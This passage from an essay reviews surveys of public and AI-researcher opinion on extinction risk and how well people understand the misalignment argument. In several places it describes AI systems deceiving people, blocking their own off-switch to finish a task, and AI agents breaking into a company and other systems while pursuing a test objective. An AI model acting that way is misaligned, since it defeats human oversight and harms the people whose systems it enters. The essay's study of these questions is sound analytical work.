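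When YouGov asked in that earlier survey about nine possible causes of human extinction, 70% thought nuclear weapons were at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, 67% said the same of a world war and 62% of an act of God. AI got 44%, ahead of a worldwide inability to have children (36%) and an alien invasion (25%). If a quarter of the public will call an alien invasion a likely cause of extinction, some of the 44% who chose AI must also be using the word "likely" loosely.

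### Outside the United States

Much less evidence comes from other countries, and hardly any of it uses the American questions. In 2016 the British Science Association reported that 36% of people in Britain thought AI threatened the long-term survival of humanity. Later American surveys can't show a rise from that figure, because they polled a different country with different wording, though it is often quoted as the start of a rising trend. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of British and American surveys, concludes that both publics may be more concerned than optimistic, but that results vary between surveys and many people are both concerned and optimistic.

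In Britain too, attitudes to AI vary with politics. Perez and Dutta (2025) found that people with right-wing views were more positive about the benefits of a range of AI uses. Their survey covered existing applications, not extinction.

The most recent poll is Russian. From 3 to 6 November 2026, the website Naked Science and the polling company Russian Field surveyed 1,800 adults online. They asked whether fears of AI slipping out of human control were justified or exaggerated. According to Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026), 18% said definitely justified, 41% said more or less justified and 31% said exaggerated. (The newspaper describes the first two groups as more than 60%, but they add up to 59%.)

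This wording is better balanced than most because it offers both views. It is also easy to agree with, since a person can call a fear justified without sharing it. Among Russians under 30, 49% called the fears justified, compared with 68% of those over 60. In the AP-NORC poll, Americans under 30 were more worried about the pace of AI than those over 60. The questions differ too much to show that young Russians and young Americans disagree, but the contrast is evidence against a general rule that young people fear AI more because they use it more or have more of their careers ahead of them.

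## What people think the danger is

People can be very worried about AI but have the wrong danger in mind. Ron Theusch, the Minnesota truck driver, pictured the robots of *The Terminator*. Others can describe the right danger without worrying much. The teacher who wrote to Stephen Hawking in 2015 understood misalignment much better than Theusch did, but he might well have told a pollster that he wasn't concerned.

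### What a test of understanding would ask

A person understands the misalignment argument if they can explain how an AI system might do great harm even though nobody wanted it to and the system hates no one. They don't have to accept the argument. Yann LeCun thinks it is wrong, but he can state it, so a fair test would give him full marks. The table breaks the explanation into parts.

| What a person would need to know | A question that would test it | Have pollsters asked the public? |
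|---|---|---|
| Companies train AI instead of writing out its behaviour line by line | What is a chatbot doing when it answers you? | Yes |
| Training can produce a goal that nobody intended | Could an AI do serious harm without a hacker or a bad instruction? | Apparently not |
| Very different goals lead to the same sub-goals | Why might an AI try to avoid being switched off? | Only whether it can, not why |
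| Capable systems are hard to correct | Could people always switch off an AI that misbehaves? | Only whether people might lose that ability, not why |
| The danger doesn't depend on consciousness, malice or a body | Would an AI have to be conscious to be dangerous? | Apparently not |

Field asked AI experts whether future systems will be tools without goals of their own, and whether people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Pollsters could ask the public the same questions.

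Most people misunderstand how chatbots work, which is the best-tested part of public understanding of AI. *How do people think AI works?* (2026) reports a survey in which only 28% correctly said that a chatbot uses patterns it has learned to guess which words should come next. Another 45% thought it looks up the exact answer in a database, 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a person in the background writes each answer. Regular users did no better, with 27% correct.

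These mistakes make misalignment hard to imagine because they leave out the possibility that an AI could have a goal nobody chose. If a chatbot followed a script, somebody would have written every harmful sentence in it, and the remedy would be to delete those sentences. If it only looked things up, the worst it could do would be to give someone bad information.

Even people who correctly answer that a chatbot predicts words may not know that companies also reward it for results, and the misalignment argument starts with those rewards. The database answer is also less wrong than it used to be, since many chatbots now search the web before they reply.

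Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a poll of 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, bears more directly on the case for misalignment. The pollsters asked what AI can already do and scored 16 of the answers. Many people knew that AI can't experience emotions. Just under half correctly judged its ability to deceive humans, and even fewer its ability to act to prevent its own shutdown. If people had got their idea of AI from robot films, they should have made the opposite mistakes, crediting machines with too much feeling and too much resistance.

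People who scored well were also more worried. Among high scorers, 77% called the prospect of AI becoming impossible to control a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 52% of low scorers. The scoring partly creates this gap, so it doesn't establish that knowledge makes people worry. On the questions about deception and shutdown, the alarming answer earns the point, so a worried person who guesses will score higher than a relaxed person who guesses.

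Two questions out of sixteen probably can't explain a 25-point gap. But low scorers were also less enthusiastic about the benefits. Only 68% of them thought curing diseases was a good reason to develop expert-level AI, against 91% of high scorers. Some low scorers may just have paid less attention to the survey and picked fewer strong answers of any kind.

### Robots, tools and search engines

In *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Coughlan and Dihal instead let people describe AI in their own words. They surveyed 1,078 people in the United Kingdom through a market research panel, well before ChatGPT existed, and asked everyone who had heard of AI how they would describe it to a friend. Of the 622 who answered, 42% gave a plausible definition, meaning one about computers doing things such as learning or making decisions, and 25% mentioned robots.

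Both figures exclude people who hadn't heard of AI or gave no description. Only about a quarter of the whole sample gave a plausible definition, and about one in seven mentioned robots.

A person who says "robots" may be thinking of a factory arm or a vacuum cleaner. Just 14 people mentioned fiction, and only two of them named *The Terminator*. Another 36 wrote something like "scary" or "creepy" without saying what worried them.

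Cave and colleagues then gave respondents a definition of AI and eight statements about what it might do, four hopeful and four fearful. Respondents said which ones they had heard before and rated each on two ten-point scales, one from concerned to excited and the other from unlikely to likely. The table counts only answers in the three points at the relevant end of each scale.

| Name and content of the story | Had heard it | Concerned | Thought it likely |
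|---|---|---|---|
| Obsolescence: we over-rely on machines, which replace humans in jobs, relationships and socialising | 55% | 51% | 35% |
| Ease: computers do more tasks for us | 53% | 13% | 48% |
| Uprising: computers become more powerful than us | 44% | 45% | 30% |
| Dominance: smarter weapons strengthen our military | 30% | 34% | 42% |
| Alienation: we prefer AI to human company | 20% | 51% | 18% |
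| Immortality: medicine lets us live forever | 19% | 21% | 19% |
| Gratification: AI becomes the perfect friend | 16% | 30% | 18% |
| Inhumanity: we become more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 12% |

People feared being replaced or isolated a little more than being overpowered. The researchers admit that through an oversight the descriptions of obsolescence and alienation overlapped, so the survey can't separate the fear of losing work from the fear of losing human company. They also write that most respondents thought four of the stories likely. More people did rate those four likely than unlikely, but fewer than 50% rated any one of them likely.

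The statement labelled "uprising" said only that AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us. It didn't mention robots, machines becoming conscious or machines hating people. Someone who dreads Skynet could agree with it, as could someone who has read Stuart Russell or someone thinking only of computers that beat people at chess. The 45% who were concerned were therefore troubled by the idea of powerful machines, but we can't tell which version they had in mind.

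Cave and colleagues found that people of lower socioeconomic status were less likely to know the uprising story (39% against 47%). This surprised them because British tabloids so often put the Terminator next to news about AI. If people learned the story mainly from tabloid pictures, those of lower socioeconomic status would probably be more likely to know it.

Americans describe AI in similarly undramatic terms. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked nearly 13,000 people between May 2023 and August 2024 to complete the sentence "AI is like … because …". They kept 11,790 answers, used software to group similar ones, and merged the groups by hand into 20 common metaphors. The most frequent were a tool (10%), a brain (10%), a search engine (9%), an assistant (8%) and a robot (8%), and the least frequent of the 20 was a thief (0.5%).

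The robot group includes references to the Terminator, but also descriptions of a robot that processes information and has no feelings. Comparisons with robots became more common during the study, while comparisons with search engines and computers became rarer. Overall, people also described AI in increasingly warm and human-like terms.

A few metaphors come close to a premise of the misalignment argument. One respondent compared AI to a dog that learns tricks because its trainer rewards it, which is a fair description of training, but animal comparisons together made up only 2%. Another 4% chose a genie or a similar figure. A genie could illustrate the argument well, because genies in stories grant the wish as worded, but one person chose it only because it can create both positive and negative things.

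Cheng and colleagues asked Americans how AI works, not what could go wrong, and told them that accuracy didn't matter, so the scarcity of answers like "wolf" and "thief" doesn't show that respondents felt safe. The answers are better evidence of how people picture AI before they hear the case for misalignment. Tools and search engines have no goals, so a person who thinks of AI in those terms has to change that picture before the argument can begin.

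### Whether the danger needs a mind

Critics of robot films often say that the public believes AI must become conscious before it can be dangerous. No survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to have included a question about this. The evidence is indirect and doesn't settle whether the critics are right.

*The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025), a review of the research, reports that people attribute little or no sentience to present robots and chatbots. In one study, people rated a social robot about as capable of fear and pain as a dead person. When an AI system claims to have feelings, people tend to treat the claim as pretence.

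A person can doubt that AI will ever feel anything and still be afraid of it. In September 2026, 73% told Quinnipiac they were concerned about AI threatening human survival. If half the public thought AI would never have emotions, the two shares would add up to 123%, so at least 23% of people would hold both beliefs. The half is an assumption, not a survey result, but if it is roughly right, many people may fear AI without expecting it to feel anything.

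The idea of agency is a less obvious obstacle. Someone who thinks that only a being with free will can have goals may take the statement that an AI "pursues its own goals" to mean that the machine has free will, and so reject it. That wouldn't necessarily be ignorance, since philosophers have long argued over agency. But people explaining misalignment could avoid the dispute by describing a system that picks whichever action scores best.

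### Why people reject the warning

The most informative study, Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, is about people who don't accept the risk. Researchers showed 1,101 Americans the Center for AI Safety's (CAIS) 2023 statement, which ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and asked whether they agreed and why. They then sorted the explanations of the 342 who disagreed into categories, and one explanation could fall into several.

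| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 | What it responds to |
|---|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% | The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% | Usually unclear |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% | How capable AI is, and how soon |
| AI will stay under our control | 8.8% | The argument, though often through a mistake about how AI works |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% | A wider question about AI |
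| AI isn't sentient, sophisticated or autonomous enough | 5% | Partly the argument, partly the film version |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% | The film version |
| AI has no body | 0.6% | The film version |

The most common reason for rejecting the statement was that other problems are more urgent, and many respondents named climate change. A person could follow every step of the misalignment argument and still hold this view. Younger people gave this kind of reason more often than older people (43.3% against 27.8%). The statement also encouraged such comparisons by mentioning pandemics and nuclear war. Several people objected to the comparison but agreed that AI was a problem, so they might have accepted a statement about AI alone.

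People who said "not yet" were making a claim about capability, which the argument does depend on. One pointed out that Siri couldn't even transcribe text messages reliably, a reasonable observation in 2023 about the technology on people's phones. Rethink Priorities was struck by how many people thought this settled the matter, since a danger some years off may need years of preparation. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would defend something like the respondents' view, because they expect institutions to adopt AI slowly enough to learn from smaller failures. Few of the respondents gave that reason or any other. It would be worth asking them again after the Hugging Face break-in.

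Misunderstanding is easiest to see in the answers about control. "It will only do as programed," wrote one person. This is a good reply to a film in which a machine overrides its programming, but it misses the misalignment argument, in which the system does exactly what its training produced and the training produced the wrong thing. Another respondent, who admitted to not fully understanding AI, asked why someone couldn't just shut off the computer. This is one of the points where the argument most needs support, and the off-switch calculation is an attempt to provide it.

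One respondent argued that companies can clearly control what AI does, because they have managed to filter out illegal and sexual content. Rethink Priorities lists this among apparent confusions, but the filtering is evidence that training can shape behaviour, and any defender of the misalignment argument has to answer it. The usual answer, also given to LeCun's proposed safeguards, is that developers can filter only what they think to look for.

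Of the 5% who called AI incapable, some meant that it wasn't intelligent enough, which is again a claim about capability. Others said it couldn't be a big problem without consciousness, or that it had no reason to take over because it felt no emotion. Those objections address the danger shown in films rather than the case for misalignment, since the system in the off-switch example has a reason to block the switch even though it feels nothing.

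If nobody gave more than one of these reasons, 17.3% of the people who disagreed gave a reason classed under control, incapability, science fiction or lack of a body. That is about 59 people, or roughly one in twenty of everyone surveyed. Some of them shouldn't be counted as mistaken, because they only meant that governments could regulate AI.

This figure is low for a misunderstanding that researchers complain about so often, but more people usually hold a belief than volunteer it in a sentence or two. Someone who wrote only that AI wouldn't cause extinction may have been thinking that robots are too clumsy. Rethink Priorities also warns that people may not know their real reasons. It recruited respondents through the online platform Prolific and didn't weight the results to represent the country.

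### What comes to mind without a prompt

Without a prompt, few people name AI as a cause of extinction. In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next hundred years. After weighting, 58% named climate change, 42% nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction, 37% pandemics and 25% cosmic events such as asteroids. AI was named by 9%, about the same as natural disasters.

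When YouGov offered people a list of threats the year before, 17% chose AI, more than named it in the open question. Climate change, pandemics and asteroids all did worse on the list, partly because people picked about two threats from it but wrote down three of their own. That makes the higher figure for AI more significant. Rethink Priorities suggests that the idea may not occur to people until someone mentions it, or that they think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly. If they are embarrassed, the films could be partly to blame, but the survey can't show which explanation is right.

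The Existential Risk Observatory, a group concerned with public awareness of AI risk, has asked Americans a similar question four times. The share who named AI among their top three causes of extinction was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the latest survey. With samples of 300, the margin of error on the latest figure is about five percentage points, so chance can't explain the whole rise.

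The Observatory's own researcher calls the method rough. Some participants didn't take the questions seriously, some contradicted themselves, and he doesn't think the 24% means much by itself. Readers added that a person may know about the danger from AI but consider three others more likely. Another reader thought that if a quarter of the public lists AI, awareness-raising is nearly done.

How many people are aware of AI risk depends on what counts as awareness. The Observatory counted anyone who wrote "robots" or "computers", and Rethink Priorities also put robots and AI in one category. A respondent who knew of the subject only from *The Terminator* would have counted as aware in both surveys. The figures show how many people connect AI with extinction, but not whether they are thinking of film robots or misalignment.

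When people are asked about AI harms in general, they mostly worry about everyday ones. Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025 and gave them a list of 20 harms. The most common worries were job loss (64%), becoming unable to think for oneself (56%) and misinformation (52%), according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking to AI*.

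AI Scroll's *What 81,000 People Want from AI* reports that when the company behind the chatbot Claude interviewed its users, 26.7% raised unreliability and 6.7% raised existential risk. Claude users aren't typical of the public, but they have spent more time than most people with a system that doesn't quite do what they want. They seem to see this as a product making mistakes, whereas the argument for misalignment is about a system that competently pursues the wrong goal.

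### People or machines

In September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll asked Americans which of two dangers concerned them more. 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% chose autonomous AI agents harming humanity. Another 2% volunteered that neither would happen, and 12% had no opinion.

Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, took this to mean that Americans are "much more worried" about people using AI to do harm. But the poll asked only which danger concerned people more, so it can't show that they are "much" more worried. Someone who fears misuse slightly more than autonomous agents counts the same as someone who fears only misuse. The 52% who chose misuse also can't all have dismissed autonomous agents, because 73% in the same poll were concerned about future AI threatening human survival.

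People can fear misuse more without misunderstanding the risk. Fraudsters already use AI, and many people who know the misalignment argument well think a terrorist with a capable model is the nearer danger. But the result counts against the idea that robot films have fixed the public's attention on rebellious machines, because more people still chose misuse by humans two months after AI agents had broken into a real company, when the news was full of warnings about rogue AI.

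The 33% figure for "autonomous AI agents doing harm" is harder to interpret, because the phrase covers both an agent that hates people and one that harms them on the way to a high test score. Bryson Gillette's poll had a better option, "systems pursuing their goals in harmful ways", which describes misalignment without malice. In that poll, 64% called this a good reason not to develop expert-level AI. People therefore seem to accept the idea when a pollster suggests it, but they rated all six listed risks similarly, between 59% and 64%, and may not have distinguished between them very carefully.

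### Misunderstanding and informed disagreement

The surveys are strong evidence that most people don't know how companies produce AI systems, but much weaker evidence that films have filled the gap. When people answer in their own words, very few mention a film, a hostile robot or a conscious machine. More mention a tool, a search engine or a lost job. The typical person probably has no version of the misalignment argument in mind, rather than a false one. If so, someone explaining the argument to strangers would spend less time correcting ideas from The Terminator and more time explaining what training is.

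It is hard to say how much of the public's disagreement is informed. A well-informed person could rank climate change higher, expect the danger later or worry more about criminals, but so could someone who first heard about the subject in the survey. To tell these people apart, a researcher would have to explain the argument, check that respondents could repeat it, and then ask whether they agreed. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* reports an informal poll in which AI Impacts did the first of these. AI Impacts ran the poll four times, found the results very confusing, and describes it as small and scrappy.

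People who agree with the warnings have faced less scrutiny. Rethink Priorities sorted the explanations of people who rejected the extinction statement, but not of those who accepted it. In an earlier survey, 59% of Americans accepted it. Many of the comments from people who accepted it just repeated that AI was a risk. They may include both people who had worked through the argument and people who were thinking of Skynet.

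## How well AI researchers know the argument

Unlike most of the public, AI researchers know how companies train a chatbot, so they already know the first premise of the misalignment argument. The rest of the argument, about unintended goals, shared sub-goals and correction, comes from the separate AI safety literature, and people can build AI for a whole career without reading it.

### Who took Field's survey

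Field measured this most directly, in a survey of 111 people who study or build AI. They were about 10% of the 1,090 people he emailed, most of whom had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. He also emailed about 100 PhD students, roughly 20 of his LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship where he did the project. A graduate course in machine learning or a year of professional experience was enough to qualify, so his "experts" include students. Field accepts that people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply.

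He describes the sample as 66.3% academics, 16.3% industry staff, 9.3% safety researchers and 8.1% others. Those percentages fit 86 people (57, 14, 8 and 7) rather than 111, presumably because the other 25 stopped before that question. The average answers he reports for safety researchers are all multiples of one seventh, so they probably come from seven people.

### What the 21% and the 63% mean

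Field asked participants to rate their familiarity with four ideas from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning. They could answer "never heard of it", "heard of it", "know a little", "know a fair amount" or "know it well".

In his abstract, he writes that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals lead to the same sub-goals. The abstract is misworded, because the body of the paper gives 21% as the share who said they knew the idea well or a fair amount. In one of his tables, 63% had either never heard of it or knew only the name, so at least 37% had heard of it. The true share is higher, because some of the 63% knew the name.

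The middle column below is what remains after subtracting the two figures Field gives.

| Idea | Never heard of it, or only heard of it | Know a little | Know a fair amount or well |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI alignment problem | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors) | 58% | 19% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 16% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (building AI to pursue what a wiser humanity would want) | 77% | 15% | 8% |

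These figures are low for a profession that is asked about the subject so often, but they only measure familiarity with terms. In the same survey, 43% had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation, a textbook term for choosing the rule that makes the fewest errors on the training data, although many of them must do this in their work. A researcher could likewise understand why a coffee-fetching robot would avoid being switched off, yet not know that the idea has a name. Participants also rated their own familiarity, and Field didn't ask them to explain the terms.

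He suggests that cartoonish versions of the danger, such as the Terminator, may be one reason experts don't know the technical work. This is a guess, because he didn't ask where they first encountered the subject. When asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, at least one participant described AI becoming conscious and trying to eliminate humans "like many movies".

### The objections researchers raise

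Field took the main part of his questionnaire from interviews by Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford. In February and March 2022, Gates spoke to 97 machine learning researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each, presenting arguments for risk from advanced AI and discussing their reactions. Gates (2022) described the project in a talk. The invitations asked about the benefits and risks of AI and didn't mention AI safety. Few people replied, which Gates says biased the sample towards friendly researchers.

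Field used a language model to extract the objections from 42 of the transcripts and rewrote the nine most common as statements. Several concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The table shortens some of the wording. The last three columns are averages on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

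| Statement | Share who agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may have a welfare that we should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
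| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation and control drives will spontaneously emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

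Most participants (77%) want researchers to be concerned, but many (43%) also think the risks are overstated, so at least one in five agreed with both statements. The two views are consistent. Catastrophic risks include terrorists using capable models as well as misalignment.

Safety researchers and academics respond to the statement about self-preservation in nearly the same way, probably because it includes the word "spontaneously". In the off-switch calculation, the AI blocks the switch as a way to finish its task, so nothing emerges spontaneously. Someone could therefore disagree with the statement because they know the argument, or agree with it because they are thinking of Skynet waking up. The groups differ much more on whether people can always turn an AI off, which is a better test of whether they know the argument.

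Field sees two clusters of belief in the answers. In the "controllable tool" view, future AI has no goals of its own, people can turn it off, and warnings are exaggerated. In the "uncontrollable agent" view, AI develops drives of its own and researchers should worry about catastrophe. The first group also wants AGI sooner. Agreement that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI averaged 3.4 among those who wanted to build AGI soon and 1.8 among those who never wanted to build it.

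Field's numbers don't establish that these clusters are two polarised camps, although a later economics paper, *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), describes them that way. Correlated answers don't imply two types of people, any more than the correlation between height and weight does. Academics averaged close to the midpoint on six of the nine statements, which would happen whether they were split into two moderate camps or spread along a line with most people in the middle.

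### Does knowing the argument make researchers worry?

People who knew the safety ideas were more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Among those familiar with instrumental convergence, 29% expected future AIs to be mere tools, compared with 41% of the rest. Only about 23 people were familiar with instrumental convergence, so chance could easily produce the second gap.

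Field concludes that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises. *The Economics of p(doom)* goes further and says that experts' disagreement "follows partly from" how much they have been exposed to safety arguments. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, so the worry may come first. Colleagues could also influence both what a researcher reads and what they fear. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and the belief that the risks are overstated is also modest, at −0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other.

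The safety researchers add to the problem, because they know the vocabulary and chose their jobs partly out of concern. About 26 people in the survey were familiar with scalable oversight, and about four of them thought we can always turn AI off. None of the seven safety researchers can have agreed, since their answers averaged 1.29 and so add up to only nine. If all seven knew the term, leaving them out raises the share who agreed from 15% (four in 26) to 21% (four in 19). That still leaves a gap of 20 points with everyone else, but with so few people, the gap is on the edge of what chance could explain.

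Field also ran an experiment, which is a better way to find out whether learning the argument changes minds. Software randomly assigned each participant one of four short texts:

- an excerpt from Stuart Russell's *Of myths and moonshine*, which makes the case for misalignment
- *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a warning by Bill Joy that deals mostly with other technologies
- a vivid scenario of the near future from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*
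- a WIRED article about blocking malicious uses of AI, which served as the baseline because it mentions neither AGI nor existential risk.

Participants then rated the nine statements again. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and no text clearly raised it more than the others. Readers found Russell's excerpt the most plausible and convincing, so they could apparently think well of an argument without changing their views much.

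The experiment was too small to show that reading has no effect. Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 per text. If their answers varied as much as they had before the reading, the averages of two groups would have to differ by about 0.7 points on the five-point scale to stand out from chance. Comparing each person's answers before and after the reading is more sensitive, but it could still miss a small shift. The reading also took less than five minutes, and a few pages may do little to change a view someone has held for years. Still, the only part of the survey that could have shown knowledge causing concern did not show it.

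Gates's interviews were longer, and the interviewer could answer objections. Five or six months later, 51% of the researchers said the conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs. That looks more promising, but there was no comparison group, the sample was friendly, and a researcher can remember a conversation as important without having become more worried. Gates also found that machine learning researchers preferred material that was by other machine learning researchers, more technical and less philosophical. Russell's excerpt was well received, which fits the preference for a fellow expert, though the excerpt is not very technical.

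### What thousands of AI authors expect

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has led four much larger surveys of AI researchers, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), covered 2,778 people who had published at leading venues. One question asked how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The middle 90% of the 1,321 answers ran from 0% to 70%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026).

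Grace's team collected the fourth set of answers in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that the team emailed 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies (a 10% response rate) and analysed 1,580 of them. The median answer had doubled to 10%, and the mean had risen to 18.3%.

The doubling of the median from 5% to 10% overstates how much opinion changed, since the mean rose by only about two percentage points. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few of them change their minds. Across three pooled versions of the question, 51% of respondents answered at least 10%, so the median barely reached 10%.

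Researchers are also further apart than the middle of the range suggests. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, points out that a quarter of them gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more. He takes this to mean that the field can't agree on anything. By contrast, Kauk put the same question to 241 language models and found that they agree quite closely. Their median answer was 10%, and most gave loss of control as the most likely cause. He thinks they are probably repeating what people have written, including these surveys. Someone who asks a chatbot may therefore think that experts agree on a number.

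Aaron Scher of the research institute MIRI gave the survey's median as a 10% chance that AI "kills us all", according to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026). His summary omits part of the question, which also covered futures in which people survive but permanently lose their power. The question doesn't specify a cause either, so a researcher who fears engineered viruses and has never thought about misalignment can answer 10%. The figure therefore shows how worried researchers are, but not how well they know the argument.

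Wording affects researchers' answers as it does the public's. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When Grace's team asked about automating every occupation, the even-odds date was 2098.

A response rate of 10% could also bias the results. Grace argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the surveys are, and in 2023 her team found that most groups of researchers replied at similar rates. Similar response rates are reassuring, but they can't show whether worried people within each group were more likely to reply. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented too, because those companies now publish less at the venues the surveys draw on.

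Some of these company researchers are very worried. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* covers interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more. The nonprofit behind the interviews found interviewees through its own contacts and says safety staff are overrepresented, so the interviews don't show what the typical employee thinks.

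### Other dangers come first

Most AI researchers, like most of the public, worry about other things more than misalignment. In the 2024 survey, 83% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, and 77% said the same about large-scale manipulation of public opinion. For a powerful AI with badly set goals, the figure was 46%. Portfolio cites a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question.

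A poll of 103 researchers by the technology site Cybernews got a similar ranking in October 2026, three months after the Hugging Face break-in. According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, 37.9% called malicious use the main danger of the next ten years, and 28.2% chose economic and political effects such as the concentration of power. Both ranked ahead of misalignment. Yet more than four in ten of the researchers put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe this century at 10% or higher.

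"Catastrophe" can mean different things in these surveys. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 risks had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nothing changed. The examples given were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A severe enough cyberattack could cause losses that large without threatening anyone's survival.

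### Sceptics who know the argument

Some researchers know the case for misalignment and reject one of its premises. One of Field's participants wrote that "Intelligence and Autonomy are orthogonal" (a system can have a lot of one and little of the other). The participant also disputed the claim about learned goals, writing that language models have no motivations or objectives of their own. That position was easier to defend before AI agents spent weeks breaking into other people's systems, though a sceptic can reply that the agents got their objective from a test that people had set.

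Others doubt that current methods will produce systems that are capable enough. In Field's survey, only 27% thought existing methods could produce AGI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that in the Cybernews poll, 52.4% thought AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, although 22.3% thought it already existed. A participant who had read one of Field's texts objected to extending a trend line indefinitely, since the same reasoning about computer chips would predict impossibly small transistors. That is a fair criticism of a forecast, but it doesn't address what would happen if such systems did arrive.

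Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, is harsher. In CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), he calls the arguments "sci-fi" and says AI companies are drawn to them because they help with recruitment. He almost certainly knows the subject, which counts against the idea that scepticism is just ignorance. But a company's motive for liking an argument doesn't show which step is wrong. Yann LeCun offers a more specific alternative. TVW quotes him as saying that the biggest danger is the capture and central control of AI, because AI will filter all the information people receive. Someone who fears this may see strict safety rules as part of the problem.

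Other experts object to giving a number at all. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports on a Swedish newspaper's survey of 50 Nordic researchers and other experts. Three mathematics professors in Gothenburg put the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of control by 2050 at between 60% and 80%. Others called the evidence for a catastrophe very weak, and a third group thought that too little is known to make an estimate. Averages of experts' estimates leave this last group out.

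Field's survey also doesn't support the opposite explanation, which a sceptic might offer, that people worry because they don't know how the machines work. The most concerned people were slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning, but this difference was even smaller than the one behind Field's explanation. Field connects the divide to researcher Jacob Steinhardt's distinction between engineers who reason from the faults of existing systems and philosophers who reason about very advanced ones. Engineers may not anticipate faults that appear only in more capable systems, and philosophers may describe systems that nobody ends up building.

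Researchers who take either approach have had more to discuss since AI agents began causing real incidents. In November 2026, Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* reported that many premises of the case for extreme risk were still strongly contested, but that some formerly sceptical observers of the industry had partly changed their minds. Field's participants answered more than a year before the Hugging Face break-in. The agents' behaviour there bears directly on two of his statements, that AIs will be tools without goals and that people can always turn them off.

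## Effects on research funding and careers

Many people, including Kelsey Piper, think robot stories have damaged work on AI risk. The usual explanation is that the stories made the subject embarrassing. The full argument has five steps.

1. AI researchers hear about the risk, think of killer robots and laugh.
2. Academics depend on their colleagues for jobs, grants and good reviews, so they avoid a subject that makes colleagues laugh.
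3. Few people apply for money to study it, and few funders offer any.
4. Little good work appears.
5. With so little work to point to, the subject still looks like science fiction, and the laughter continues.

The loop is plausible, but it requires both that films cause the ridicule and that the ridicule keeps people and money away. Researchers' ridicule and people's decisions to stay away could each have had other causes.

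### What researchers and funders remember

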